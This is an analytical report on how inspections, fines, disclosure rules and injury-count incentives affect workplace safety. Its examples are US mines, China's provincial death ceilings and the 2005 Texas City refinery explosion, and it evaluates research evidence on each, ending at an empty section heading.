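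MSHA had also been missing some of its required inspections. In October 2007 it announced the 100 Percent Plan, a promise to complete them all. It moved inspectors to the offices that most needed them and logged nearly 190,000 hours of overtime in a year. Accidents began to fall at the start of 2008.

Other events could have caused that fall. Owners might have been slow to react to the fines, or the deaths of nine people at Utah's Crandall Canyon mine in August 2007 might have frightened them. Gmeiner and Gmeiner tested these explanations by comparing mines under different MSHA local offices, some of which increased their inspections much more than others. They grouped mines by the change in their local office's inspection rate and checked whether each group's accident trend changed when the plan began. If fines or fear had caused the improvement, the trend should have changed in every group.

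The accident trend improved only where inspections had risen by more than the median. Among surface mines whose local offices had the largest increases (the top quarter), accidents per mine per quarter fell by an extra 0.099 each year. The extra fall was 0.044 in the next quarter of mines and 0.003 in the bottom half, where it could easily be chance. Underground mines showed the same pattern, but those estimates are less certain because there are fewer such mines.

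To get an overall figure, Gmeiner and Gmeiner assumed that the extra decline lasted for two years. Surface mines with above-median increases would then have had 0.146 fewer accidents per quarter by the end of 2009, a reduction of 42% from their 2007 average. Underground mines would have had 0.592 fewer, a reduction of 22%.

### Why the true effect is probably smaller

The raw averages changed much less. At surface mines with above-median increases in inspections, accidents per quarter fell by 9%, from 0.348 in the last nine months of 2007 to 0.318 in 2008 and 2009. At the other surface mines they fell by 6%. Underground, accidents fell by 9% where inspections had risen most and by 12% elsewhere.

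Part of the gap exists because the headline figures are for the end of 2009, and the average reduction over the two years would be about half as large. The other main reason is that Gmeiner and Gmeiner compared each group with its own earlier trend. Accidents had been roughly level at the mines that later got many more inspections and were already falling at the others, so they attributed a fall in the first group to the plan and a similar fall in the second to the existing trend.

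This is reasonable if accidents at the first group of mines would have stayed level without the plan, but national figures cast some doubt on that. MSHA recorded 3.93 injuries per 200,000 hours worked in 2005, 3.50 in 2007 and 3.06 in 2009, so the rate fell by almost the same amount in the two years before the plan as in the two years after it. A very large effect at half the country's mines should have made the second drop noticeably bigger, although the comparison is imperfect because Gmeiner and Gmeiner counted accidents per mine, not injuries per hour worked.

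The increase in inspections was also modest. At the surface mines with above-median increases, the inspection rate was 41% higher than in the last nine months of 2007, but only 16% higher than the average from 2004 to early 2007. At the underground mines, the corresponding increases were 11% and 4%. It would be surprising if so few extra inspections prevented a fifth of all accidents.

The evidence that inspections helped is stronger than the evidence on how much they helped. Offices that hired more inspectors raised their inspection rates more. When Gmeiner and Gmeiner sorted mines by the increase in inspections that staffing predicted, the estimated effect at surface mines shrank by about a third but did not disappear. They also found that mines with many accidents but few extra inspections showed no change in their accident trend, although these mines had plenty of room to improve.

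### Inspections without fines, and fines without inspections

MSHA never increased inspections while keeping the old fines, so we can't tell from the 2007 changes whether more inspections alone would have worked. If an owner has a 50% chance of being caught with an unguarded conveyor, a $68 fine has an expected cost of $34, and raising the chance to 70% adds only $14. With a $586 fine, the expected cost is $293, and the same increase adds $117. The higher fines may have made the extra inspections effective.

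The same arithmetic makes the lack of response to fines puzzling, because in this example the new fine raises the expected cost by $259, more than twice as much as the extra inspections do. Gmeiner and Gmeiner suggested that owners may treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule, or that even the new fines were too small to matter. Owners may also have responded too slowly for the effect to be detected, since the fines were in force for only three quarters before the plan took effect. Inspections also remove hazards directly, since an inspector who finds a missing guard makes the owner install one, whatever the fine.

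Much larger penalties may reduce injuries. The 2006 law created a category of "flagrant" violations, with fines of up to $220,000 each. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (Li, 2022) found that injuries fell by 20% at coal mines after MSHA cited them for a flagrant violation. Few mines receive such a fine, so this result is compatible with no detectable response to the general increase in penalties. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the drop, if inspectors tend to find flagrant violations at mines having an unusually bad year.

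### Threat effects and corrective effects

Inspections and fines can reduce accidents in two ways. A *threat effect* is a change owners make because they might be inspected or fined. A *corrective effect* is a change that follows an actual inspection or fine, such as a repair the inspector ordered. If most of the benefit comes from the threat, inspectors can protect miners at sites they haven't yet visited, but if most of it is corrective, the benefit is mainly limited to the mines they visit.

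Gmeiner and Gmeiner set out to measure the threat effect, but they acknowledged that their estimates may also include the effect of repairs. The extra inspections uncovered more violations, and each one led to a repair. One of their checks suggests that the announcement alone did little. They sorted mines by how far the local office had previously fallen short of its required inspections, which is roughly how many extra visits owners should have expected. At surface mines, this measure had a weaker link with accidents than actual visits did.

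Earlier research had found almost no deterrent or corrective effect. Kniesner and Leeth (2003), in *Data Mining Mining Data*, used quarterly records of underground coal mines from 1983 to 1997. They measured the threat to each mine by how often inspectors penalised other mines in its district, and the corrective effect by the mine's own inspections. They ran more than 200 versions of their analysis, varying the injury measure, time lags and statistical method.

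Only one version of Kniesner and Leeth's analysis showed a clear reduction in injuries from the threat of enforcement. None showed a reduction from inspections of the mine itself, which they attributed to inspectors going where injuries had already happened. They chose the version most favourable to inspections and calculated that MSHA would need 3,584 more inspections to prevent one injury, at a cost of $463,966 in inspectors' wages. They valued the prevented injury at $219,443, so even in this best case extra inspections would cost about twice what they were worth.

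That calculation appears to contain a mistake. The injury figure in the formula is for a single mine, while the inspection figure covers all 572 mines in operation. The 3,584 inspections would therefore prevent one injury at each mine, or 572 in total, which is one for about every six inspections. The paper's other results support this reading. The favourable version implies that 10% more inspections ending in penalties, about 420 extra inspections of all kinds in a quarter, would prevent roughly 60 injuries. Inspections would then be very cheap, at about $800 in wages per injury prevented.

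Choosing the best of 200 results greatly exaggerates the likely benefit, so this doesn't show that inspections work. It does mean the case against them rests on the many versions that showed no clear effect, not on the cost figure. Those versions come from a period when the average fine on a citation was $184 and a typical mine already had four or five safety inspections a quarter. An extra visit could have had less effect then than in 2008, when fines were several times higher and some mines still weren't getting all their required inspections.

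### Random inspections in California

Inspectors tend to go to dangerous places, which is a problem for all the mine studies. Random selection avoids this, and California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in high-injury industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected. Injury rates fell 9.4% more at the inspected firms, with a confidence interval from 2.1% to 17.7%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%, though with an interval from 8% to 51%.

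The study was not quite a randomised trial because Levine and his colleagues did not have the list of firms the agency had sampled from. They built a comparison group by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. The U.S. Department of Labor's review of the paper, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated the evidence as moderate for that reason. It noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

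The 9.4% reduction is mostly a corrective effect, because firms in both groups faced the possibility of an inspection. Any threat effect would be additional. The firms were not mines, and many had not been inspected for at least two years, so an inspection may have found more to correct than it would at a frequently inspected coal mine. Even so, 9.4% is a more believable guide to what an inspection achieves than the 42% estimate from surface mines.

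### After a disaster at another mine

Mines can also become safer when owners are frightened, even if inspectors do nothing new. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) studied five disasters between 2000 and 2014 that each killed at least five people, including the 2010 Upper Big Branch explosion in West Virginia. It excluded the mines where the disasters happened and compared other underground coal mines in the same state with mines elsewhere.

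In the second year after a disaster, less severe accidents at neighbouring mines fell by 17% and deaths by 83%. MSHA did not inspect these mines more than before. State employment data suggest that companies hired about 280 more managers and supervisors per state on average, perhaps to oversee safety. Gowrisankaran and colleagues thought that public outrage had made owners expect harsher consequences if an accident happened at their own mine. Internet searches for mining accidents rose most in the states where the disasters had occurred.

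The 83% figure is unreliable. Deaths were nearly as far below their usual level in the years before the disasters, although chance could explain those earlier dips. Gowrisankaran and colleagues advised caution about the size of the effect. Their margins of error treat each mine as separate evidence, even though all the mines in a state experienced the same disaster. With only five disasters, the true uncertainty is probably larger. The fall in less severe accidents is more convincing, because there was no similar fall before the disasters.

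A single death at a mine had a different result. MSHA's inspections there rose by about 30% over the following year, and inspectors found about a third more violations. Less severe accidents fell by 14% in the second year, but severe accidents did not change significantly. That decline is closer to a corrective effect and is similar in size to the California result.

### Safety records in financial reports

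One section of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which is mainly a banking law, requires companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to include their mines' safety citations and other records in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also file a separate notice whenever MSHA issues an "imminent danger order" for an especially serious hazard. This information was already public on MSHA's website, so the law changed who was likely to see it.

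Hans Christensen of the University of Chicago and three colleagues compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* Citations fell about 11% more at the SEC-registered companies' mines, and injuries 13% more. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that this group had 151 owners and that the citation figure is a rate per hour of inspection, so the fall wasn't a result of inspectors spending less time at those mines.

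Mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a company reported an imminent danger order in the new SEC filings as when the order appeared only on MSHA's website. Socially responsible investment funds responded especially strongly. Share prices also reacted more negatively, by 1.4 percentage points at the median. The researchers concluded that many investors either had not known about the MSHA data or had found it hard to use.

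Companies report their own injuries, so a rule that makes injuries embarrassing gives them a reason to report fewer. Citations per inspection hour also fell, which is some reassurance because inspectors write those. Another complication is the Upper Big Branch explosion, which killed 29 people at a publicly traded company's mine in April 2010, a few months before the law passed. If the explosion alarmed listed companies more than private ones, the comparison would attribute some of its effect to the disclosure rule.

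### What safety costs in output

Miners who spend more time checking roofs and machinery spend less time digging. Economists measure this as a fall in output per hour worked.

| What changed | Fall in injuries | Fall in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster at another mine in the state | 17% (less severe accidents) | 11% |
| Flagrant violation at a coal mine | 20% | 6% |
| Safety records in financial reports | 13% | 0.9% |

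Gowrisankaran and colleagues asked whether the reaction to a disaster was worth its cost. In the second year after a disaster, deaths fell by 0.25 and less severe injuries by about 8 per million hours worked, which is about a year's work for 500 people. They valued a prevented death at $6.5 million, based on the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, and a prevented injury at $30,000. The total benefit is about $1.9 million per million hours.

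The mines would have needed about 12% more hours of work to dig the same amount of coal, which costs $4.8 million at $40 an hour. The reported ratio of costs to benefits is 2.7, though the paper's individual figures give 2.5. The reaction would have broken even if preventing a death were worth about $18 million. If deaths did not really fall, the benefit shrinks to about $0.24 million and the cost is 20 times as large.

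This cost comes from mines that were responding to a disaster and received no extra inspections, so it is weak evidence on whether inspections are worth their cost. Li likewise estimated that the output lost after a flagrant violation was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. Some safety improvements may cost less. After the disclosure rule, injuries fell by a similar amount with far less lost output, perhaps because investors' attention prompted listed companies to make cheap improvements they had been neglecting.

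The inspection studies found no clear economic loss. Levine and colleagues detected no effect on employment, sales or firms' survival, and Levine (2012) told Congress that workplace inspections save American employers billions of dollars a year. Gmeiner and Gmeiner could check output only at coal mines, where a preliminary analysis found that it differed little between mines with many extra inspections and mines with few. They calculated that an additional surface inspection would be worthwhile if it cost less than about $30,000 in 1990 dollars. Even if they overestimated the effect tenfold, the limit would be about $3,000, which would pay for many hours of an inspector's time. This comparison leaves out what the mine spends on repairs.

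### Injuries and enforcement in 2025

There were 28 deaths in American mines in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, down from 31 the year before, according to MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026). A change of three deaths could easily be due to chance. The injury rate was 1.77 per 200,000 hours, about half its 2007 level. Coal mines had a higher injury rate than other mines (2.73 against 1.52) but only 5 of the 28 deaths.

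Inspectors issued 87,372 citations and orders in 2025 and assessed $62.4 million in fines, an average of about $710 each. The average was about $210 in 2005, before the new formula, and $900 in 2008. Total fines peaked at $159.7 million in 2010 and then fell by more than half, while the injury rate kept falling. Safer mines commit fewer violations and pay less, so these trends don't show that fines are unnecessary.

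MSHA averaged 41 inspection hours per mine in 2025, almost the same as in 2024. Coal mines received 224 hours each and other mines 21, partly because coal mines are larger and more often underground. These figures may not yet reflect recent changes at the agency. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), an advocacy report, describes understaffing and funding cuts at MSHA since January 2025, and staff reductions at the commission that hears disputes over fines. In 2008 inspections rose most at the offices that gained inspectors, so a loss of staff could reverse some of that increase.

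Injury counts also leave out slower harm from mining, such as black lung, an incurable disease caused by breathing dust. Perkins and colleagues cite government research published in August 2026 that found the disease in about 32% of long-serving underground coal miners in Central Appalachia. That is the highest level since 1978, even though the injury rate at coal mines has fallen by more than a third since 2007.

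## Rewards tied to injury and death counts: two US mines and China's provinces

MSHA fines mine owners for the hazards its inspectors find. A company or a government can instead reward people for a low count of injuries or deaths and let them work out how. Two American mines did this with trading stamps in the 1970s, and their accidents fell sharply. China began tying officials' promotions to death counts in 2004, and reported deaths fell by almost half. The American figures are mostly believable, but Chinese officials probably manipulated some of theirs.

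### Trading stamps at two open-pit mines

In 1972 a uranium mine in Wyoming's Shirley Basin started rewarding workers who avoided injuries with trading stamps, which they could exchange for household goods. The Navajo coal mine in Arizona copied the scheme in 1975. *The Long-Term Effects of a Token Economy on Safety Performance* (Fox, Hopkins and Anger, 1987) covers the uranium mine until it closed in 1983 and the coal mine until 1985. Before the scheme, one mine lost about eight times as many working days to injuries as the average American mine, and the other about three times as many.

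Workers received stamps with their pay if they had gone a month without an injury that kept them off work or led to a compensation claim for a doctor's care. More dangerous jobs earned more stamps. At Shirley Basin, an office worker got 300 and an electrician got 700. Each worker got another 200 to 700 if everyone under the same supervisor had also avoided injury. An electrician on a safe crew could collect 1,400 stamps a month, enough for a gas barbecue after 15 months. A committee also awarded stamps for safety suggestions that the mine adopted and for acts that prevented accidents.

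Injured workers lost their awards for one month if they missed a day or two of work, and for up to six months if they missed more than ten days. Their colleagues lost the group award for at least a month and didn't get it back until the injured person returned. Workers who damaged equipment lost a month's award for every $2,000 of damage, and their group lost its award too. Anyone who failed to report an accident or injury lost all stamps for a month, and so did the group.

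The penalty for not reporting was weak. Suppose a worker would lose *n* months of stamps for a reported injury, and *n* + 1 months for hiding it and getting caught. The worker keeps more stamps on average by hiding the injury if the chance of getting caught is below *n*/(*n* + 1). That threshold is 50% for an injury that would lose the worker one month of stamps and 86% for one that would lose six. But after the first year, the stamps cost the Navajo mine only roughly $25 per worker per year in 1970 dollars, and a worker who hid an injury could not claim compensation for it.

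| | Shirley Basin (uranium) | Navajo (coal) |
|---|---|---|
| Days lost to injuries at the end, as a share of the earlier average | 11% | 2% |
| Lost-time injuries after two years, as a share of the earlier average | 15% | 32% |
| Yearly cost of accidents and injuries before the scheme (1970 dollars) | $294,000 | $368,000 |
| Average yearly cost during the scheme | $29,000 | $39,000 |

The savings were between 13 and 28 times what the mines spent on stamps. The Navajo mine had no deaths or permanent disabilities after the scheme began.

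### How much of the fall was real, and how much was due to the stamps

Independent records support the injury figures. Doctors had to confirm lost-time injuries. At Shirley Basin, injured workers filed their own reports with the state's compensation office, and these matched the company's reports exactly. State and federal investigators also made unannounced checks on a small share of injuries and found no discrepancies. These checks make it unlikely that the company omitted reported injuries from its records, but they would not detect injuries that workers told nobody about.

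Fox and colleagues argued that the steep fall in days lost showed that injuries had become less severe, because it is hard to hide an injury that keeps someone at home. But the scheme also gave injured workers a reason to return early, which would reduce days lost without preventing any injuries. They could lose another month of stamps for every extra day or two away, and their coworkers were waiting for the group award.

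Repair bills are better evidence than injury counts that accidents fell, because a wrecked dump truck is much harder to conceal than a miner's sore back. Less equipment damage accounted for 80% to 90% of the savings, and outside auditors checked the costs.

It is less certain that the stamps caused the improvement. Both mines chose to adopt the scheme because their records were so bad, which makes regression to the mean likely. Fox and colleagues replied that the gains had lasted more than a decade, but a return to a mine's usual level after some unlucky years should also last. Stronger evidence is that over the last ten years of the scheme, the rate of days lost was about a quarter of the national mining rate at Shirley Basin and a twelfth at Navajo. Some of that gap may reflect the type of mine, since the national figure includes underground mines.

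At Shirley Basin, injuries were already falling before 1972, and the first year's fall in lost-time injuries continued that trend. The paper has only two years of earlier data for that mine, but five for Navajo. Navajo's scheme started three years after Shirley Basin's, and its days lost dropped soon afterwards. The gap between the two schemes makes a common cause, such as a new federal rule, less likely. But two mines are a small sample, and their managers may have made other changes at the same time.

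David Fox designed the scheme while he was Shirley Basin's safety engineer, and the mining companies paid for the research. The outside checks limit how much this could have affected the figures, but not how much it could have affected his interpretation of them.

Both mines also had other safety measures in place before they introduced the stamps. They trained new workers, held safety meetings every two weeks and inspected every area weekly, and their safety staff could stop unsafe work. Fox and colleagues warned that the scheme might not work without the training. The results therefore suggest that a small incentive can help where workers already know what to do and have the power to do it.

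### Massey Energy's prizes and the Upper Big Branch explosion

Massey Energy, a large coal company with mines in Appalachia, ran a similar scheme in the 2000s. Occupational Health & Safety's *Safety Incentives in Action* (2008) describes a football-themed contest called the Raymond Safety Bowl. Miners earned a third of their points for working a month without a lost-time accident, a third if their team did the same, and a third if the whole mine did. They could spend the points on prizes such as camping gear and electronics. The magazine reported that lost-time accidents fell by 47% in a year.

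The Pump Handle (2007), a public health blog, asked whether a miner whose teammates were counting on those points would report a sprained back. Unlike the stamp scheme, Massey's points depended only on lost-time accidents and absences, so an injured miner who came to work on light duties could still count as safe.

In January 2006 a fire killed two men at Massey's Aracoma Alma mine in West Virginia. Insurance Journal (2008) reported that MSHA was giving the mine and its neighbour an award because their miners had worked 574,000 hours in 2007 without a lost-time injury. At that year's national rate for underground coal mines, miners working that many hours would have had about 14 such injuries. Even if the two mines were twice as safe as average, the chance of a year with none would be about one in 900. The record therefore looks too good to be luck, so either the mines had become extraordinarily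 safe or some injuries went unrecorded.

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at another Massey mine, Upper Big Branch, killed 29 miners. MSHA's investigators audited the mine's injury records and published the results in the agency's official report, *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion*, by Page, Watkins and colleagues.

| Lost-time injuries per 200,000 hours | US underground coal mines | Upper Big Branch, as reported | Upper Big Branch, after the audit |
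|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2007 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 2008 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 11.5 |
| 2009 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 10.2 |

In 2008 and 2009 the mine reported only a little over half of its lost-time injuries. Schmidt, in *Some Massey accidents not reported*, writes that the audit also found unreported roof falls. An internal review by MSHA (2012) concluded that the company had concealed several injuries.

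Even by the incomplete figures, Upper Big Branch was worse than average in three of the four years, but the company-wide average hid this. Schmidt's *Massey highwall earns safety honor* gives Massey's rate in what the company called its safest year as 2.33, against 2.77 for the industry. Six months after the explosion, Massey Energy still described 2009 as the safest year in its history.

An accurate injury count would still not have measured the danger that killed the 29 miners. Page and colleagues concluded that methane caught fire at a coal-cutting machine with worn bits and missing water sprays, and then set off coal dust along miles of tunnels. Mines must spread crushed rock over coal dust to stop it from exploding, but 78% of the dust samples taken after the disaster contained too little rock. In the 2009 fiscal year, inspectors had issued more orders for serious, negligent violations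 at Upper Big Branch than at any other US coal mine.

The investigators blamed managers who put production ahead of safety. Security guards warned mine staff when inspectors arrived, which gave foremen time to fix or hide problems. Managers threatened to fire foremen who stopped work to repair the ventilation. Managers also recorded some hazards in an internal production log but not in the official safety book.

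The prizes may have had little to do with the unreported injuries, since miners who feared for their jobs had a stronger reason to keep quiet. The case does show that a company can run a safety contest and celebrate low injury rates while punishing the people who try to remove the most serious hazards.

### China's death ceilings

In February 2004 China's workplace safety regulator set each province a yearly maximum number of accidental deaths, known as a death ceiling. It set separate ceilings for categories such as coal mining, road accidents and fires, and one for all accidents together. Exceeding a ceiling could harm an official's chances of promotion. The regulator also published each province's figures in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper.

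In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) found that reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, or nearly 8% a year. They then tested whether officials had manipulated the figures.

The test compares each province's reported deaths with its ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 3,000. Accidents are partly random, so across many provinces and years, totals just below the ceiling, such as 2,990, should be about as common as totals just above it, such as 3,010. If officials adjust the figures to stay within the limit, totals will pile up just below it, leaving a gap just above. Researchers use a density test to check whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

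Fisman and Wang found a sharp drop at the ceiling in all eight categories they examined. For total deaths, a drop that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The drop was smallest for fires and for workplace accidents that killed three or more people, which are harder to hide or reclassify. Except in coal mining, totals after nine months showed no similar drop at three-quarters of the ceiling, so the drop appeared only in the final three months, when officials could see how close they were to the limit.

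Officials near the ceiling could have made a real effort late in the year, perhaps by closing dangerous mines until January, but that alone is unlikely to produce such a sharp cutoff. If a province needed to keep its deaths below 770 in the last quarter and took measures that should bring them down to 740, it would still exceed the limit by chance about one time in seven. Officials can finish just under the limit much more reliably if they can also decide how to classify a few deaths.

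The rules on road deaths gave officials one way to do this. According to a Chinese newspaper report that Fisman and Wang cite, a death counted as a road death only if the victim died within seven days of the accident. Officials close to the ceiling so had a reason to keep badly injured people alive for at least eight days, even if they were unlikely to recover. Road accidents caused nearly 80% of the deaths covered, so this rule could have had a large effect on the total.

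Under-reporting was probably widespread from the start. China's reported road death rate in 2005 was about half the American rate, and its reported workplace death rate was almost the same as America's, which is hard to believe for a much poorer country. The ceilings then gave officials a reason to leave out more deaths each year, which would exaggerate the 45% fall.

Provinces also had a reason not to report too large an improvement. The regulator based each year's ceiling largely on the previous year's deaths, and a province that reported 10% fewer deaths tended to get a ceiling about 5% lower the next year. This discouraged real improvement as well as extreme manipulation, and helps explain why so many provinces finished only slightly below their ceilings.

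### "No safety, no promotion"

Some provinces passed the pressure down to local officials through "no safety, no promotion" laws, which blocked an official's promotion if deaths in their area exceeded its ceiling. Guangdong adopted the first in 2005, and 20 of China's 31 provinces had such laws by June 2015. Because provinces adopted the laws at different times, researchers could compare provinces that had them with provinces that did not.

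In provinces that adopted the laws during the study, the chance of exceeding a ceiling fell by about 10 percentage points, from 19%. The evidence is weak because the result was significant only at the 10% level. Among provinces that met their ceilings, those with the laws were no further below the ceiling than those without. A broad improvement in safety would probably have lowered deaths in these provinces too. The laws may instead have encouraged local and provincial officials to cooperate in keeping the reported figure under the ceiling.

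*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) is more favourable to the laws. It covers publicly traded companies in dangerous industries such as mining, chemicals and construction from 2008 to 2013. Companies whose senior managers included a former high-ranking official had two to three times the worker death rate of other companies. The gap was smaller in provinces with "no safety, no promotion" laws.

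Fisman and Wang think safety officials had been lenient with well-connected companies and became stricter once their own careers were at risk. That would be a real gain in safety, but the same laws also gave officials a reason to help these companies hide deaths. Company reports and the regulator's records agreed closely on accidents with three or more deaths, which is some reassurance, though both could leave out the same smaller accidents.

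### Regulators and mine owners who hid deaths together

Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, found that coal mine death rates rose when control moved from the central government to local authorities. The increase was larger under locally born regulators, who would find it easier to make deals with mine owners.

Yang, Krul and Sims (2022), in *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups*, collected 180 cover-ups, involving 1,053 deaths, from official reports, court records and news stories. In 153 of them (85%), the people responsible tried to hide the whole accident. In the other 27, they reported too few deaths, and in 25 of these the false number put the accident exactly one severity class lower. After an explosion killed 36 workers at the Babao mine in 2013, for example, the first report gave 29 deaths. Thirty or more would have brought an investigation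 by the State Council, China's cabinet.

Local officials took part in at least 17% of the cover-ups, including four of the five that involved 30 or more deaths. Mine owners also paid victims' families to stay silent, typically two to three times the standard compensation. After three miners died at one mine in Hunan, the owner offered each family 1.3 million yuan (about $160,000) and held back part of it until the deaths had stayed secret for five months.

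These are only the cases that came to light, so they can't show how many deaths went unreported. They suggest that a death count is less trustworthy when the people who keep it can also be punished for the deaths. In 68% of the cases the mine had all its licences, so unlicensed mines were not the only problem.

### Why coal mining probably did become safer

China's official figures show coal mine deaths falling from 3.85 per million tons in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019, and some of that decline was almost certainly real. If mining had not become any safer, mines in 2019 would have been hiding about 47 deaths for every one they reported. That is very unlikely, even in a system with many cover-ups.

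Closing small mines probably explains a large part of the decline. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that small mines run by townships and villages had almost ten times the death rate of large state-owned ones. The government began closing them in the late 1990s and started merging others into larger mines in 2006. If small mines dug 30% of the coal at 10 deaths per million tons and large mines dug the rest at 1 death per million tons, the average would be 3.7. Reducing the small mines' share to 10% would lower the average to 1.9, a drop of nearly half, even if no individual mine became safer. Closing a mine eliminates the hazard, which is the top level of the hierarchy of controls.

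The incentives may have contributed to these closures. In *Race to Safety*, Shi and Xi studied coal-mining deaths in 163 Chinese cities between 2001 and 2011. Deaths in one city tended to rise and fall with those in other cities in the same province, but not with those in nearby cities across the provincial border. Officials compete for promotion mainly within their own province, so Shi and Xi concluded that cities were trying to keep up with their rivals. The link became stronger after 2005, when the central government introduced tougher punishments for officials over serious accidents. They also report that Sichuan's officials felt under pressure because Shanxi had closed many small mines, and responded by setting safety targets for every city in their province.

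Cities could also compete by hiding deaths, which would produce a similar pattern. Shi and Xi checked whether the link was stronger in the last quarter of the year, when manipulation would be most tempting, and whether it varied with a city's distance from the provincial capital. They found no sign in either test that under-reporting explained their result, though they accept that some took place.

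China introduced the ceilings, closed mines and tightened central regulation within the same few years, and it gave every province a ceiling at the same time. Researchers therefore have no comparison group for estimating how many lives the ceilings saved. Fisman and Wang accept that deaths may really have fallen and that officials may then have adjusted the final figures to ensure they met the target.

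### When a reward changes the harm and when it changes the count

People respond to a reward for a low count in whichever way is easiest for them. At Shirley Basin, hiding a serious injury meant giving up compensation and deceiving a doctor or supervisor in exchange for a few months of stamps. In China, an official one death over the ceiling could lose a promotion, and could often avoid that by reclassifying a single case. Larger rewards strengthen the motive both to prevent accidents and to hide them. A fixed threshold makes this worse because one more or one fewer death can decide the whole reward. A payment that changed a little with each death would at least avoid that problem.

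Who does the counting matters just as much. Doctors and the state compensation office, who had no stake in the stamps, checked the two American mines' injuries. China's provincial governments reported the same deaths that the central government used to judge them. Hospitals that can avoid a penalty by changing a billing code have a similar conflict of interest. Paying for independent records may therefore improve a reward scheme more than raising the reward would.

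The people receiving the reward also need the power to reduce the danger. Truck drivers can slow down, and Chinese officials can close mines. The miners at Upper Big Branch could not repair the ventilation without risking their jobs, so no prize offered to them could have made the mine much safer. It would have been better to reward the managers who controlled the ventilation, but not for reducing lost-time injuries, because injury rates can fall while the risk of an explosion remains. They also fell at BP's refineries before the Texas City explosion.

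## The 2005 Texas City refinery explosion

A low injury rate also hid the danger at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, where an explosion killed 15 people on 23 March 2005. Operators had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and BP's first explanation focused on their mistakes. The fullest account, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), draws on 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents. It attributes the deaths not only to the operators' mistakes but also to broken instruments, an outdated vent, badly placed trailers and years of spending cuts.

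### How the tower overflowed

The accident happened after a maintenance shutdown, while operators were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. Amoco, which owned the refinery until its 1999 merger with BP, had found from 15 years of its own data that incidents were ten times as likely during a startup as in normal running.

The unit included a 170-foot tower that separated lighter liquids from heavier ones. Operators were supposed to keep only a few feet of liquid at the bottom. The level gauge covered a five-foot span within the lowest nine feet, so if the liquid rose higher, nobody could tell how much the tower held. The night crew filled it to about 13 feet. One alarm sounded, but a second, independent alarm failed. The operator who filled the tower left before his shift ended, and the day crew learned little about his work beyond a vague line in the logbook.

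At 9:51 a.m. the day crew began pumping more liquid into the tower. The written procedure called for a steady flow out of the bottom to storage tanks, but after a confused exchange about which tanks were full, the control-room operator closed the outlet valve. For about three hours, liquid entered the tower and almost none flowed out.

During that time the gauge reading fell from 97% to 78%, while the true level climbed to 158 feet. The gauge measured the level by how strongly the liquid pushed up on a submerged part, and its settings did not match the liquid's density at operating temperature. Once liquid covered that part, adding more did not change the reading. As the tower warmed, the liquid became less dense and pushed up less, so the reading dropped. The operator expected the level to drop during heating, so he believed the gauge. The crew could not check the level by eye because the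 tower's sight glass had been too dirty to read for several years.

Shortly before 1 p.m. the operators noticed that nothing was leaving the tower and opened the outlet. The hot liquid flowing out passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in, so the tower's contents expanded and began to boil. At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that ran 148 feet down to three relief valves. The weight of the liquid in the pipe tripled the pressure at the valves, which opened for six minutes.

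They released about 52,000 gallons into a blowdown drum, a vessel with a 113-foot stack open to the air. The drum dated from the 1950s and had no flare to burn off the vapour. A safer design would have had a flare and a drum large enough to hold the liquid. The drum's alarm failed too, and liquid shot out of the stack. It evaporated into a cloud that spread to a group of contractors' trailers, the closest 121 feet from the drum. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the cloud at 1:20 p.m. The blast injured 180 people. All 15 who died were contractors in or near the trailers, and none was involved in the startup.

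### What better training might have prevented

A better-trained operator could have caught the problem with simple arithmetic. About 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower, and a faulty flow meter showed about 4,100 leaving. Even if that reading had been correct, the tower would have been gaining some 660 barrels an hour. BP had not taught its operators to make this calculation or warned them about overfilling a tower. They learned mostly on the job, which rarely included a startup, and from computer lessons that tested their memory for facts. BP had simulators for practising emergencies at its Cherry Point refinery and at the chemical plant next door, but not for this unit.

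Training was poor partly because BP cut spending on it. Between 1998 and 2004, the budget of the department that trained staff at Texas City and nearby plants fell from $2.8 million to $1.4 million, and its own staff fell from 28 to eight. The department's head said the company had switched from classrooms to computers to save money. The unit's own training coordinator spent only about 5% of his time training people, because managers kept giving him other work.

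More experience would not have helped, because the operators had learned from earlier startups to overfill the tower. Of the unit's 19 startups since April 2000, including this one, 15 had taken the liquid above the gauge's range. Operators knew that too little liquid could damage a furnace, so they deliberately kept the level high. If BP had replaced the crew, the next one would probably have learned the same habit, as one would expect from Reason's argument against the person approach. But the habit can't be the whole explanation, since the previous 18 startups had not caused a disaster. This time, unusually, the outlet stayed closed for three hours without anyone realising what that meant.

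Staffing and the design of the control room, which a training course would not have changed, made this more likely. The operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five or six hours a night. He was running three units, which BP estimated took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in normal operation. Reviews in 1999 and 2001 had recommended a second operator for startups, but managers did not provide one that day. The only supervisor who knew the unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody with the right experience took over. The control system showed the flow into and out of the tower on separate screens.

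### What equipment and siting could have prevented

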